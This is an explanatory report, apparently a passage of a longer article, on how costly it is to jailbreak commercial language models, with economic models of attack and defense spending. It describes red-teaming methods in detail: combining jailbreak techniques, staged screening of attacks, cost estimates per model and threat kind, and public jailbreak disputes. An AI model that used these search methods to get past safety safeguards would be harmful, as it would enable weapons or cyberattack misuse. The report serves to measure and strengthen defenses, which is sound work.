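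Models may be becoming more alike, because developers often train them on the outputs of a few leading models. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures how many different attacks it takes to break every model in a group. The researchers' software looks for the one attack that breaks the most models, removes those models and repeats the search on the rest.

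For a group of eight models, the average was 5.4 attacks per harmful request. It fell to 4.1 after the researchers trained all eight on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. For a group of six, it fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7. Some of the decline could come from each model getting weaker on its own. In a group of ten small models, though, average individual robustness fell by 5.3%, while the group measure, set to count attacks on 85% of the models, fell by 15.0%. Shared training data therefore seems to let attackers use one search against more models.

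### Which side gains more from sharing

Defenders can also share attacks. An attack is a piece of text, so once one developer has found it, others can use it as a training example or a test. If finding a jailbreak costs $3,000 and repairing a model costs $1,000, four developers working separately would spend $16,000 in total, but only $7,000 if one found the jailbreak and told the others. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open models, and gave the full set to the British and American government testing institutes. They published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model.

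Transfer can also help a developer detect attacks. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* studies whether small models can screen requests before they reach a large one. In one example, a jailbreak made for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model also worked on a model with 125 million parameters, which takes about 1/560 as much compute to run on the same text. This kind of filter benefits because attacks on robust models tend to work on weak ones too. An attacker who knew about the filter could look for jailbreaks that work only on the large model, but that would add a constraint to the search.

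Sharing a jailbreak widely also makes it less useful to attackers. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly, because companies patch the ones that circulate, so they took techniques from public jailbreaks and wrote new versions. A patch may block one version but leave the technique usable. Similarly, adversarial training in Howe and colleagues' experiments protected unevenly against attacks it hadn't covered. Developers can share attacks privately without making them less useful for defense, while a jailbreak posted on a forum may be patched within days.

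Sharing prompt injection attacks probably helps defenders more than attackers. The victim chooses the agent, so an attacker can't pick a weaker one. When a company fixes a model it hosts, it protects every user at once. The main exceptions are people running old copies of open models.

Jailbreaks are different because the attacker chooses the model. If four developers share every fix and a fifth ignores them, someone who wants help with a weapon can go to the fifth, and safeguards differ greatly between developers. An open model that is capable enough for the task makes the problem worse, since the attacker can remove its safety training and doesn't need an attack that transfers from another model. Sharing fixes still helps when the only models capable enough are closed and all their developers take part. Otherwise, the attacker only has to break the least protected model that can do the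 job.

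## What it costs to break the models now deployed

The cost to break a model is how much an attacker should expect to spend to find a working attack on it. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published estimates of this cost for four leading commercial models in its AI Security Leaderboard. Its testers spent an average of about $58 for each universal jailbreak they found on one model and $278 on another. They found none on the other two.

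### How the testers searched

Timm and colleagues began with 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Some techniques carry the harmful request, while others disguise it, pressure the model or send a fixed follow-up message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500.

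The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Trying all 1,500 combinations on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the testers dropped weak combinations early.

| Stage | Requests per kind of threat | Success rate needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 | 50% |
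| 3 | 72 | 75% |

A combination that passed the last stage counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and kind of threat.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Cost per find, random search | Found among 500 expert choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 | 0 |

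On Grok 4.5, 77% of the combinations the expert chose were universal for at least one kind of threat, compared with 6.3% of the random combinations. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert used the same 67 techniques as the random search and didn't tailor them to any model. The two searches' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across these two models and the five kinds of threat, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses as the random search, but more efficiently.

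Developing a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that works for at least one kind of threat cost $58 on average. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates this result by saying that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked for every kind. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for biological threats on that model.

### The cost formula

The $58 and $278 figures are total spending on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to check that it works reliably, so Timm and colleagues estimate the expected cost of finding and confirming a single one in an appendix.

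Their imagined attacker picks a combination at random, tries it on eight requests and discards it unless it works on at least half. A combination that survives gets a longer test, with 103 requests in total, and must succeed on at least 75%. That is enough requests to tell a true success rate of 85% from one of 75% about four times in five. The attacker stops at the first combination that passes. The expected cost is

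c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (n / W) × R

Here c is the average price of one attempt and s is the share of combinations that survive the short test, so the expression in square brackets is the average number of attempts per combination. The pool contains n combinations, of which W should pass both tests, so the attacker must try n/W on average. R is at least 1 and raises the cost when the successful combinations are variations on the same idea.

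Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, a tenth of combinations survive the short test, 50 out of 1,000 pass both tests, and R is 2. The attacker goes through 20 combinations, averaging 17.5 attempts on each, at a total cost of $70 after the correction for R. Giving every combination the full test would cost $412.

The published estimates show a similar saving. They range from $719 to $6,200 for an attacker who skips the short test, and are much lower for one who uses it:

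| Kind of threat | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosive | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

The ranking of threats by cost can reverse depending on the measure. Cyber was the cheapest kind of threat on Grok 4.5 by average spending per jailbreak found, at $24, but the most expensive by the formula, among the four kinds for which random search found anything. The formula gives less weight to jailbreaks that barely pass and to near-copies, and either adjustment could explain the difference.

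The correction for near-copies is debatable. An attacker who draws at random from this pool is equally likely to succeed on each draw whether or not the working combinations are similar. R makes more sense as a measure of how exposed a model would be after its developer patched one technique.

### What zero finds can show

If each random combination has a probability r of being a universal jailbreak, the chance that 1,000 of them all fail is (1 − r)^1000. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 0.3%, so finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 tries rules out a higher r with 95% confidence. An attacker would then have to try at least 334 combinations on average to find one. FAR.AI estimates that this search would cost more than $14,200.

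The bound depends on the amount of testing as well as on the model. Testing 10,000 combinations without finding a universal jailbreak would have made the bound ten times as high. The bound also applies to the average cost, and some attackers will spend less. If r is 0.3%, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding a universal jailbreak within the first 100 combinations.

The published bound of $14,200 is probably too high for an attacker who uses the short test. It equals about $43 per combination, or 41 cents for each of 103 requests. If nearly every combination fails on the first eight requests, the attacker rarely needs the other 95, and the bound falls to about $1,100. The published figure is the same with and without the short test, so it seems to be based on running the full test every time.

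Even $1,100 is well above every finite estimate in the table, so the models' ranking would not change. FAR.AI's "over a hundredfold" spread is less certain. The real gap could also be far larger, because a search that finds nothing sets no upper limit on the cost.

### Errors and omissions in the test

Three automated evaluators scored each reply for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and an attack counted as a success only if the reply satisfied all three. FAR.AI staff checked 600 replies by hand and found that the evaluators had flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

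Those misses make the 75% bar much harder to reach. If the evaluators missed the same share of successes for every jailbreak, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. For biological threats, they missed a third of successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67% on average. The misses are probably uneven, because ten expert combinations passed the bar for biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the zeros for biology are weaker evidence than the others.

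Timm and colleagues accept that they may have undercounted successes, but argue that error rates were similar enough across models for the comparison to hold. They could estimate the share of missed successes only for Gemini and Grok, because the replies they checked from Claude and GPT models contained no real successes.

More importantly, Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adapts to its target, including the white-box gradient attack and UK AISI's automated black-box search. Running such a search for every combination and request would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore resemble the near-zero rates reported for many defenses before Nasr and colleagues broke them with adaptive attacks.

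The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they leave out the labor of building it. And the evaluators didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct.

### Results for newer models

OpenAI and Google have released newer models since July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with a chemical or biological weapon. The chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, and 5.7% and 6.2% on Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same chance, a first success on chemical weapons would take on average about 71 attempts on Astra and 18 on Neon.

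These rates can't be converted into FAR.AI's measure, because attacks might succeed on a few percent of attempts even if no jailbreak works on most requests.

A new model can also lack a protection that the previous one had. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of Astra with its external biology classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. Earlier OpenAI models tested without those classifiers had refused more often. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers would have compensated for the weaker model.

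Safeguards also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless biology questions rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. A July measurement of the cost of breaking a model may therefore be out of date by December.

### The dispute over Fable 5

FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about five weeks after its release on June 9. By then, several people had reported breaking it. Within days of the release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have used several AI agents together to obtain harmful material on cyberattacks and chemistry. The security expert Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that Pliny had bypassed the restriction on help with cyberattacks. Anthropic argued that the posted examples didn't prove a real jailbreak of its core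 safeguards, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026).

A separate Amazon jailbreak reportedly prompted the government's restrictions on June 12. It made Fable search for software vulnerabilities, according to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Willison (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who read the White House's report on the jailbreak. By her account, Fable refused to review insecure code for security flaws but agreed to repair it, and the testers then manually turned the repairs into scripts that test the patches. She considered this normal behavior for a model used in cyberdefense. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave no more help with malicious activity than other public models did.

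These reports are compatible with FAR.AI's zero, partly because they count different things. The bug bounty program 0DIN runs its catalog of known jailbreaks against each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports how many still worked:

| Model | Working jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalog | Universal jailbreaks found by FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 130 | not tested |
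| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11 | 0 |

The two measures can differ widely, as they do for Opus 4.8. A jailbreak that worked on 30% of requests could be useful to an attacker but would be well below FAR.AI's threshold.

FAR.AI also tested a different version of Fable 5's defenses from the one Pliny attacked in June. Anthropic had added the new safeguards by the time it restored the model on July 1, and FAR.AI's test began around July 13. FAR.AI's result of zero therefore can't show that Pliny's attack had failed.

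The choice of requests also matters, because FAR.AI tried to exclude any request with a plausible innocent purpose, whereas programmers fix insecure code every day. Pliny could also change tactics after a refusal, while FAR.AI used fixed combinations.

Other tests with a lower bar also found weaknesses. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation. They succeeded up to 88% of the time, and no model they tested resisted completely.

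A common scale might prevent some of these disputes. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed rating a jailbreak by the capability it gives the attacker, its scope and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). If Anthropic's description is right, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on capability and scope. Many of FAR.AI's jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 would score high on ease of use, and those that work for several kinds of threat would also score high on scope.

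### How long experts need

UK AISI's measurements avoid one of the leaderboard's main limitations because its experts can adapt to the model they are attacking. They look for universal jailbreaks that support a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. Davies, who works at the institute, reported in December 2025 that the time needed to find one had risen over six months from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models.

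That is a 42-fold increase, which at $100 an hour would have raised the labor cost from about $17 to $700. The experts presumably gained experience during those six months, so the safeguards may have improved by more than the times indicate.

However, the 10-minute and 7-hour figures are only two data points from selected models, too few to show that a trend will continue. UK AISI still broke every system it tested. The time also depended on the subject, with biological misuse taking about five hours and other harmful content ten minutes.

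At the wage used for the $700 figure, FAR.AI's bound of $14,200 would pay for 142 hours of an expert's time, about twenty times what UK AISI needed for the harder models of 2025. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may be much harder to break than those models, but an attacker who can afford a skilled person has no reason to search at random. The expert time needed could also fall again as software takes over more of the work, even if the safeguards stay the same.

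### Holding back new models

Anthropic has paused general releases until its filters against misuse improve. The company wants time for better testing and hardening, according to AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains the company's reasoning in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on the safeguards developers choose and how they test them.

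The essay also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. The release pause is more relevant to jailbreaks, because outsiders need access to a model to attack it this way.

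A more capable model needs stronger protection, which may explain why a company would hold back its models a few months after doing so well in FAR.AI's test. Suppose a universal jailbreak costs $14,200 to find. A criminal who expects to make $5,000 from the model's help won't bother. If the next model's help is worth $50,000, the same safeguards no longer deter that criminal, even though breaking them still costs $14,200.

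During a pause, the developer also loses revenue and may fall behind competitors, and no measure of defense compute includes these losses. Amodei calls even six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Is defense gaining, or are only some developers investing?

Some models have clearly become harder to break. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for the two latest models it tested from each of Anthropic and OpenAI, and UK AISI's experts needed far longer than before. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, had until recently been fairly pessimistic about defense, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview about the leaderboard.

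0DIN's falling counts are weaker evidence because developers can patch known jailbreaks without making new ones harder to find, and because 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before it finished testing.

Defense has not improved at every leading developer, as it should have if the gains came simply from more capable models. Davies found that capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance, and credits the gains to engineering. Capability mattered more in tests by Panfilov and colleagues, though even there the early Llama models were an exception.

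Grok's record also suggests that newer models aren't automatically safer. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks for biology, while Grok 4.3 had ten with expert guidance. For every other kind of threat, though, Grok 4.5 had at least about as many as Grok 4.3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers succeeded against it 98% to 100% of the time for every kind of threat tested. A public jailbreak made for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged.

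The leaderboard contains a further clue about investment. Timm and colleagues recorded how often each company's systems blocked a plain harmful request before the model could answer. This table gives the rates for the more technical half of the requests:

| Kind of threat | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 80.6% | 97.2% | 80.6% |
| Chemical | 100% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 38.9% |
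| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 19.9% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Explosive | 100% | 5.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Cyber | 100% | 80.6% | 0% | 0% |

All four companies blocked most requests about biology, and random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of their models. The systems around Gemini and Grok blocked none of the cyber requests, and both models had universal jailbreaks for cyber threats. This fits the view that models are robust where developers work on it, although the evaluators' high miss rate for biology may explain part of the pattern.

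Defenses other than blocking requests in advance can also work. OpenAI's systems blocked only 2.8% of the chemical requests, yet no universal jailbreak worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, so its training or later checks must have stopped the attacks. On Grok 4.5, blocking 38.9% of the chemical requests wasn't enough to stop the attacks.

Anthropic deployed its classifiers in May 2025 and OpenAI deployed layered defenses that July. Both have described their methods publicly, so lack of access to the methods doesn't explain the gap between developers. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on such systems. They don't report what any company spent, so we can't use their costs to calculate how the cost of an attack rises with spending on defense. A company may have made its model a hundred times more expensive to break by spending twice as much, or a thousand times as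 much.

The gains also depend on what the attacker wants. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon would have found all four models difficult to break with FAR.AI's random search, but someone planning a cyberattack could break Grok 4.5 for an estimated $206, however much Anthropic and OpenAI spend on their own safeguards.

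## Economic models of attack and defense spending

### When an attack is worth making

Whether someone will spend $206 on breaking a model depends on what a working jailbreak is worth to them. If an attack costs C, succeeds with probability P and brings in V when it succeeds, an attacker who cares only about expected profit goes ahead when

P × V > C

If each attempt costs c and works with probability p, a success costs c/p on average, so a persistent attacker can expect to profit only if the value of a success, V, is greater than c/p. A defense can therefore deter attackers even if it always fails eventually. For example, if an attempt costs $1 and works once in 1,000 times, a persistent attacker will eventually succeed but will spend $1,000 on average, so an attacker who expects to earn $600 from a success is better off not starting.

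Attackers rarely know p in advance, but they learn about it from their failures. In the mixed set of requests described earlier, p averaged 10% but varied widely. After N failed tries at one of those requests, the chance that the next try works is 1/(10 + N). If a success is worth $50, the attacker should give up once $50/(10 + N) falls below the price of a try.

| Price of a try | Tries before giving up | Requests still unbroken |
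|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 90 | 9.1% |
| $1 | 40 | 18.4% |
| $2 | 15 | 37.5% |
| Above $5 | 0 | 100% |

With unlimited tries, every one of these requests would break. Doubling the price of a try roughly doubles the share that stays safe.

Software companies have long relied on this kind of deterrence. In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the Firefox team explains that the industry aimed to make exploits (working attacks on software flaws) so expensive that only attackers with almost unlimited budgets could afford them, and even they would hesitate to waste one on a minor target. The industry never expected to eliminate exploits altogether.

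Deterrence depends on the attacker's gain, which can be much smaller than the victims' loss. A cheap defense can therefore prevent a lot of harm if the attackers are thieves with little to gain.

### A contest between two budgets

The break-even condition takes P as given, although P depends on what both sides spend. Economists model such situations with contest functions, which give each contestant's chance of winning for any combination of efforts. They have used these functions to study lobbying, lawsuits, sports and war. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, reviews the main types.

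In the most common type, associated with the economist Gordon Tullock, the odds of winning depend only on the ratio of the two efforts. If both sides double their spending, nothing changes. That would assume an answer to the question of who gains from equal increases, so we need a version that gives each side its own exponent. With A as the attacker's budget and D as the defender's, let the odds of a successful attack be

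P / (1 − P) = A^a / D^d

Jia and colleagues describe a general form that allows this. Applying it to jailbreaks is only an illustration, with invented exponents.

To find the attack-defense slope, we hold the odds at a fixed value O and solve for A:

A = O^(1/a) × D^(d/a)

The slope s equals d/a, the exponent on D. This matches the formula w/q for adversarial training, and the measured slopes below 1 correspond to a > d.

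If both sides have the same budget X, the odds are X^(a − d). The table shows the attacker's chance of success for three pairs of exponents.

| Budget of each side | a = 1, d = 0.5 (slope 0.5) | a = 1, d = 1 (slope 1) | a = 0.5, d = 1 (slope 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 16 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 100 | 91% | 50% | 9% |

With a = 1 and d = 0.5, raising both budgets from 1 to 4 multiplies A^a by four but D^d only by two. The attacker's odds of success rise from 1 to 2, and the probability of success rises from 50% to 67%. The defender would have to spend 16 to bring that probability back to 50%.

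The result depends on the contest function. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived two common forms from simple axioms, one based on the ratio of efforts and the other on the difference between them. Suppose an attacker spends 10 and a defender 100, and both then double their budgets. The defender's chance of winning stays the same under the ratio form but rises under the difference form, because the gap in spending grows from 90 to 180.

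Only data can show which form is right. Howe and colleagues found that the log-odds of success rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of attack compute, which supports using a power of A for the attacker's side.

### What each side would choose to spend

We can also let both sides choose their budgets. Suppose a successful attack is worth V to the attacker and costs the developer L. The attacker wants to maximize P × V − A, and the developer wants to minimize P × L + D. Each side keeps spending until one more dollar brings exactly one dollar of benefit, which gives

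A = a × V × P(1 − P)

D = d × L × P(1 − P)

Both sides therefore spend the most, relative to what is at stake, when the outcome is most uncertain. Since P(1 − P) is at most a quarter, an attacker with a = 1 never spends more than a quarter of V.

With a = 1 and d = 0.5 again, V at 8, and L at 32, the attacker spends 2, the developer spends 4, and attacks succeed half the time. If a more capable model quadruples the stakes for both, to 32 and 128, the attacker spends about 7.2 and the developer about 14.5. The developer still outspends the attacker two to one, but attacks now succeed 66% of the time. If the slope is below 1, more capable models could become less secure even though their developers respond sensibly to the higher stakes.

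This calculation treats all attackers as a single attacker. Attackers who don't share what they learn would waste some of their money repeating one another's searches.

### Gaps and saturation

Fixed exponents imply the same slope at every budget. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues, however, that growing investment often favors the attacker at first and the defender later.

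Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest example is a border wall. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half the border, so doubling the wall's length much more than doubles its value. In 1940 Germany exploited the gap beyond the end of the Maginot Line, French fortifications that had not been extended, partly because of cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

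They apply the same idea to undiscovered software flaws. A program has N flaws, and each side finds some of them at random, independently of the other. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those that the defender missed. If budgets A and D are measured in the number of flaws each side expects to find, the attacker ends up with

A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws on average. With 100 flaws, each of which either side finds with probability p, this is 100 × p × (1 − p). To keep the number of usable flaws constant as D grows, A has to rise in proportion to 1/(N − D), so the attack-defense slope is D/(N − D).

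| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Flaws known only to the attacker | Chance that the attacker has at least one | Attack-defense slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 99.99% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 25 | almost 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 | 99.99% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 | 63% | 99 |

The attacker gains from equal investment until each side finds half the flaws, and loses after that. Someone who measured the slope when the defender had found 10% of the flaws would get 0.11 and might wrongly predict that attackers would stay ahead forever. The slopes that Howe and colleagues measured could mislead in the same way if adversarial training eventually covers most of a model's weaknesses.

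However, many attackers need only one flaw. Such an attacker is equally well off whether the defender finds 10% or 90% of the flaws, and still has a 63% chance of success when the defender finds 99%. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* summarizes a related argument by the security researcher Ross Anderson that a large number of hard-to-find bugs favors the attacker, because finding one is easier than finding them all.

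The defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools might make this overlap more likely. If both sides got identical results on half the flaws and independent results on the rest, the attacker's 25 usable flaws would fall to 12.5. A company could therefore benefit from running the same AI tools as its attackers.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a study of organizations that lag behind in security, points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defense. If a system has 100 flaws and attackers find half of them, they have 50 usable flaws when the company looks for none, instead of the 25 they would have if the company had fixed half of those 50.

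Some defenses never reach saturation. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, so if both sides fire twice as many missiles, twice as many of the attacker's missiles get through. The ship would be safe only behind a solid wall of interceptors, which is probably impossible because they would get in each other's way.

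A safeguard classifier is more like the warship than the border wall. Suppose two independent checks screen every request and each misses 10% of attacks. Of 1,000 attacks, 10 get through. If attackers send 2,000 and the developer doubles the total number of checks, each attack still faces two checks, so 20 get through. To keep the number at 10, the developer would need 2.3 times the original number of checks.

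### Whether software flaws run out

Garfinkel and Dafoe's prediction that defenders eventually win depends on the number of flaws being finite. Security researchers have argued about this for over twenty years. Each fix makes a program noticeably safer if flaws are sparse, but if they are dense, fixing one more is "essentially irrelevant to security", as the security analyst Dan Geer put it. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) review the debate in *Vulnerability Abundance*.

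Rescorla looked for signs of depletion in a public database of flaws. He grouped the flaws by the year they entered a program and checked whether people found fewer of them over time. For flaws introduced between 1997 and 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Even an analysis that deliberately exaggerated depletion gave the flaws a half-life of about two and a half years.

He concluded that publishing fixes might do more harm than good. An announcement tells attackers about a flaw that they might never have found, and many users are slow to install the fix. Let r be the chance that attackers would have found the flaw themselves. Disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

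r × (private damage + public damage) > public damage

Private damage is what attackers do while only they know about a flaw, and public damage is what they do after it is announced. Disclosing a flaw leads to public damage, but if attackers find it first, they cause both kinds. If private damage is $500,000 and public damage is $1 million, disclosure reduces expected damage only when the probability that attackers would find the flaw themselves is above 67%. When a system has many flaws, that probability is close to zero for any one of them.

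This argument is much weaker when the developer hosts the model, because the developer can fix the flaw before telling anyone, which leaves almost no public damage.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter challenged Rescorla's finding with more precise data on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They traced 140 flaws through seven and a half years of source code and found that 87 had been there from the start. Reports of these 87 flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Using one statistical model, they estimated that 67.6% of the original flaws had been found.

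That is evidence for a finite stock of flaws, but the stock shrank slowly. The original flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter also couldn't measure how hard people were looking for them, so reports might have fallen partly because researchers lost interest. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* and added nine years of data on Firefox. Both programs became more secure with age, but their developers didn't necessarily write safer new code.

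New code can keep the supply of undiscovered flaws from running out. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models these flaws as a pool that fills as developers introduce them and drains as people find them. Developers add η flaws a year, and people find flaws at a yearly rate of λ times the number remaining. If flaws leave the pool in no other way, it settles at η/λ. With 50 new flaws a year and λ at 0.5, the pool settles at 100 flaws. An AI tool that makes discovery ten times faster raises λ to 5 and reduces the pool to 10.

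Firefox has become a test of whether AI can find all the flaws in a program. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found, and said that "the defects are finite". Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favors defenders if they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly.

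In November OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 previously unknown flaws, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The lower number is weak evidence of depletion, because the two models may differ in skill and Firefox's code had changed in the meantime. Published counts are also weak evidence, because Mozilla has started giving separate listings to flaws that it used to group together, as Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*.

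Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos argue that flaws are infinite, and prove it by writing a program that generates new flawed modules forever. The proof holds for their program but is little evidence that Firefox has infinitely many flaws. They also estimate that attackers exploit fewer than 6% of published flaws. A defender who could predict which flaws attackers will use wouldn't need to find every flaw.

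### Whether jailbreaks are a finite stock

A jailbreak can be worded in a practically endless number of ways, but training a model to resist one attack can also protect it against others. It therefore makes more sense to count the underlying weaknesses than the wordings.

Language models could have a very large number of flaws. Mozilla expects to find every flaw in Firefox because people designed the browser in separate parts they could reason about, but nobody designed the inside of a language model that way.

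Fixes are also less reliable for language models than for software. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that a flaw is useless to attackers once the defender has found it. That is nearly true when software is patched correctly, but adversarial training often only lowers an attack's success rate, and a small change to the attack may restore it.

A new model can also replenish the stock by introducing weaknesses that its predecessor lacked, as SecureBio found with an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. In the pool model, η would jump with every release.

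The time UK AISI's experts needed to find a jailbreak rose. We would expect this if the stock of jailbreaks were shrinking, but also if the stock were endless and each jailbreak had become harder to find.

A method that ecologists use to count animals could help distinguish these possibilities. Two teams search the same model independently and compare their results. If they find n₁ and n₂ weaknesses, with m in common, the total is roughly

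n₁ × n₂ / m

If one team finds 40 vulnerabilities, another finds 30, and 12 are common to both, the estimated total is 100. If only one is common to both, the estimate is 1,200. Teams that take their ideas from the same forums would find too many of the same vulnerabilities, so the estimate would be too low.

Even a finite stock of weaknesses helps the developer only if the developer can find most of them before replacing the model. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) analyzes a similar race, in which the chance of a breach depends heavily on how quickly defenders detect attacks compared with how quickly attackers get past each defense. A defender who becomes slower at detecting attacks needs proportionally more defenses, but can also slow attackers down, for example by locking accounts or requiring human approval.

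### How much a company should spend

The best-known model of security spending comes from Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, who published it in 2002. Let L be the potential loss from a threat and v the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security. The expected loss is then vL. If spending z lowers the chance of success to S(z, v), the company's net benefit is

(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

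The company should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by only one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that spending always reduces the risk, with diminishing returns. They studied two families of functions:

S = v / (αz + 1)^β

S = v^(αz + 1)

The parameters α and β describe how well spending works. For both families, the best budget never exceeds vL/e, about 37% of the expected loss.

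Suppose a breach would cost $10 million and v is 50%, so the expected loss is $5 million. Using the first function, with α = 1 per million dollars and β = 1, the best budget is $1.24 million, which lowers the chance of a breach to 22%. Spending another $1 million would lower it to 15%, but would reduce the expected loss by only about $690,000. The 37% limit would cap this company's budget at $1.84 million, however well its spending worked.

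Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit applied more widely. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov later extended it to a large class of functions. The limit holds as long as no dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

The limit fails when the last part of a defense is especially valuable. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, used the function

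S = v × (1 − z/b)^k

where b is the amount that would eliminate the risk completely. Each dollar removes a smaller absolute amount of risk, but a growing percentage of what remains. With k just above 2, the best budget can be almost 50% of the expected loss. With k close to 1, it can be almost 100%, though this requires dropping a technical condition about the smoothness of the function.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's flaw model behaves like the case of k = 1, because each flaw the defender fixes removes the same amount of risk. Suppose 100 flaws cause a company an expected loss of $5 million, or $50,000 each. If finding and fixing a flaw costs $40,000, the company should fix all of them, spending 80% of the expected loss. If it costs $60,000, the company should fix none. The 37% limit is therefore a poor guide for a developer who hopes to find nearly all of a language model's weaknesses.

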